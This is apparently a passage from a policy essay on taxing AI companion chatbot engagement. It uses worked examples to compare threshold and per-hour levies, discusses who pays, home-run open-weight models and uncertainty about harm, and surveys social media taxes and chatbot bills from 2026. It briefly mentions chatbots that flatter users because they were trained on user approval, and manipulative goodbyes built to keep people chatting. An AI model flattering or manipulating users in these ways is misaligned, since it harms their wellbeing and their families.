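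The simple rule assumes that one person's use doesn't change how much another person wants to use. That assumption fails on a crowded road. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of MIT course notes on Diamond's paper, gives an example in which the best toll is zero even though drivers harm each other, because a toll would clear the road for a second driver who cares more about traffic than price. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so the simple rule is a reasonable approximation for them.

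### When a threshold does better

In the example, a levy like Carnovale and Ramirez's solves the problem completely. Suppose the government charges $20 for each hour above 20 hours a month. Harmless users never reach the threshold, and harmful users stop at 20 hours because any further hour is worth less than $20 to them.

| Levy | Hours for a harmless user | Hours for a harmful user | Total loss |
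|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | $2,000 |
| $2 on every hour | 8 | 38 | $1,800 |
| $20 on every hour | 0 | 20 | $4,500 |
| $20 on each hour above 20 | 10 | 20 | $0 |

A uniform tax aimed at the worst cases, as in the third row, corrects the harmful users' behavior but drives away everyone else. The result is more than twice as bad as no tax.

A threshold works this well only if heavy users are the ones who do harm. Suppose ten more people chat for 40 hours a month but do no harm, perhaps because they are housebound or learning to program. By Diamond's rule, the best rate above the threshold is then $10, which removes only half of the loss. If harmful users chatted no longer than anyone else, a threshold would have no advantage.

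There is little evidence on where to set a usage threshold for a levy. Phang and colleagues found only a correlation between very heavy use and dependence, and in Zhao and colleagues' trial the benefit of a break from AI did not depend on time spent. Nobody can say where the threshold should be until someone measures how the harm from an extra hour changes with use.

Companies could also get around a threshold. Belgroun and colleagues warn that a company might split its product into several apps, although they cite Carnovale and Ramirez's point that moving between apps gives people a natural place to stop. Users could open second accounts. More seriously, a company might cut off a user in distress at the threshold. An exemption for crisis conversations would help, but it would also give the company a reason to label more conversations as crises.

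Rules about particular features avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on who is chatting or for how long. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a paper on the experiment in which students would have paid to be rid of TikTok, finds some support for taxes but more for restricting features that make people afraid of missing out. Banning manipulative goodbyes from chatbots would likewise burden satisfied users less than taxing every hour of use.

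### Who ends up paying

The company that pays the levy may pass the cost on by raising the price of advertisements, lowering the limit on free use or charging subscribers more. If it adds the levy to a flat monthly fee, light users cover part of heavy users' share. In the 100-user example, a levy of $2 an hour on the original 1,300 hours comes to $26 per person. Someone who chats for 10 hours would pay $26 instead of $20, and someone who chats for 40 hours would pay $26 instead of $80. The fee would give neither of them a reason to chat less, so any improvement would have to come from changes in the company's behavior.

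An hourly price gives users a reason to cut back, but it falls hardest on people who depend on the chatbot. Someone who chats for 38 hours a month at $2 an hour would pay $76, which is nearly 4% of a monthly income of $2,000 but less than 1% of an income of $10,000. *Do Distributional Concerns Justify* (2025) confirms that a uniform carbon tax would likewise take a larger share of income from poorer households than from richer ones. The levy would also fall more heavily on people who feel less connected, since they tend to use chatbots more, and some of them have no other company in the evening.

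Returning the money doesn't necessarily fix this. The $2 tax in the example raises $2,200, or $22 per user if the government divides it equally. Each light user pays $16 in tax, loses $2 of enjoyment and ends up $4 better off. Each heavy user ends up $56 worse off. If the harm falls on other people, the tax is working as intended. If it falls on the heavy users themselves, giving up two hours spares each of them $40 of harm, but they are still $16 worse off, and a tax meant to protect them has moved money from them to everyone else.

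The threshold levy leaves users much better off. If heavy users bear the harm themselves, each gains $200 by stopping at 20 hours and pays no tax. A levy also costs users nothing if the company absorbs it by putting less effort into retention. Both cases suggest that a levy should be designed to change what companies do, and that large revenue from users would be a sign of failure.

### Models that people run at home

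Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company tracks how long they use it. A levy that made commercial companion chatbots expensive would push some of the most attached users toward these models, which may lack crisis alerts or break reminders.

This loophole matters less than it would for most taxes. The levy is supposed to reduce what a company gains from keeping people engaged, and nobody earns more when someone spends another hour with a model they run at home, or runs A/B tests to bring that user back. The model may still flatter the user because its developer trained it on user approval, and the user's family may still suffer as a result.

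An app that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers is different because it profits when they return. Faivre and Cen mention an exemption for open-weight models as one possible design choice, but warn that companies tend to restructure around such definitions. A levy on hosted consumer services, whatever model they use, would avoid rewarding a companion chatbot company for building on someone else's free model. Services based abroad would still be hard to tax.

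### Setting a rate without knowing the harm

Nobody knows how much harm an hour of chatbot use does, and estimates vary widely. In the earlier hypothetical example, hospital bills came to 13.5 cents per user per year. Spread over 50 hours of use, that is about a quarter of a cent an hour, and a levy of that size would be too small to change any company's plans. Justifying a levy large enough to do so would require evidence of much greater harm to other people, or of harm that users fail to foresee.

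Uncertainty about harm doesn't by itself rule out a levy. If nobody in the 100-user example did any harm, a $2 tax would cost $200 in lost enjoyment, the same amount it gains if the assumed harm is real. A government that thought both cases equally likely should charge $1, which would gain $150 if the harm is real and lose $50 if it isn't. The stakes are higher for the threshold levy, which would lose $2,000 if the heavy users turned out to be harmless and save $2,000 otherwise.

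Belgroun and colleagues point out that countries tax carbon even though the damage from emissions is hard to value. But researchers at least agree that another ton of carbon dioxide does harm. Chatbots also relieve loneliness and spare tired friends and relatives, and the trials so far have found average effects on wellbeing close to zero. If the average hour of chatbot use did more good than harm, Diamond's rule would imply a small subsidy.

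Revenue from a levy could fund research on whether optimizing chatbots for engagement harms users. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes on AI can pay for oversight, possibly including a database of mental health incidents involving chatbots. A small levy could also fund a trial comparing versions of a chatbot selected for retention with versions that were not. Belgroun and colleagues suggest spending on education and mental health care. A law would have to reserve the money for these purposes, since the government could otherwise spend it on anything. A government that comes to rely on the revenue may also be less keen to see engagement fall.

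### Existing taxes on social media and advertising

Taxes on social media and digital advertising are new, and so far they have mostly produced revenue and lawsuits. Belgroun and colleagues knew of no country with a tax like the one they proposed. Uganda began taxing social media in 2018, but it charged users instead of companies, and the researchers say the tax was meant more to silence critics than to protect anyone.

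Maryland passed a tax on digital advertising in 2021 and barred companies from listing it as a separate charge on customers' bills. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that this ban violated the First Amendment. Lawmakers can therefore decide which company owes a tax, but they have trouble stopping that company from passing the cost on to customers and telling them why.

Chicago imposed its Social Media Amusement and Responsibility Tax early in 2026. By June the tax had raised more than the city expected, and platforms were challenging it in court (Stapleton, 2026, *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan*). In December the mayor proposed spending the revenue for the first time (WTTW News, 2026, *Johnson’s Proposed Budget Spends $66.2M*). No study appears to have tested whether the tax changed how long people spend on social media.

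Illinois has approved taxes on social media and digital advertising that start on January 1, 2027. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has sued to block them (WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026)). The group argues that the taxes violate the Constitution and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 federal law that limits how states can tax online business (MediaPost's *NetChoice Sues To Strike Down Illinois Taxes On Targeted Ads, Social Platforms* (2026)). A state levy on chatbots would probably face the same challenge. A federal levy would avoid the 1998 law, which binds only states and local governments. Faivre and Cen also note that Congress can often pass tax measures with a simple majority.

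Bilyk (2026), in *Illinois ‘social media tax’ unconstitutional, illegal, lawsuit says*, describes the Illinois tax as a fee for each user. A Massachusetts bill that its sponsor presents as a tax on the mental health effects of social media would also charge companies by their number of users (CommonWealth Beacon's *It’s time to hold social media companies accountable*). Such fees are easy to collect but do nothing about overuse. A company owes the same for someone who visits for a minute as for someone who stays all night, so the profit on an extra hour doesn't change. If anything, the fee gives the company a reason to earn more from each user.

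### Proposals for chatbots

No jurisdiction appears to have proposed a levy on chatbot engagement. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes taxes on data centers, chips, robotaxis, tokens and surveillance advertising, but none on time spent chatting. Ramzanali also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. A levy on use would therefore reach two of the largest chatbot companies, which a tax on profits would miss.

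The closest federal tax bill is meant to fund jobs rather than reduce engagement. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a House proposal to charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care. Because the tax depends on value and revenue, a free user's late-night conversation would add little to the amount owed compared with a business customer's programming work.

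State lawmakers introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The measures discussed earlier rely on notices, restrictions and penalties for violations. The Addictive Design Act, the federal bill that comes closest to putting a price on users' time, also relies on them. Representative Becca Balint introduced it in July 2026. Under the bill, a company could owe up to $5,000 for each affected minor if its chatbot has features such as avatars, memory of earlier chats or conversations that can last more than two hours (IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026)).

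This is a fine for breaking a rule, so a company that complies pays nothing, however long its users chat in total. The fine would give it a strong reason to end a teenager's conversation just before the two-hour mark, but no new reason to end it sooner.
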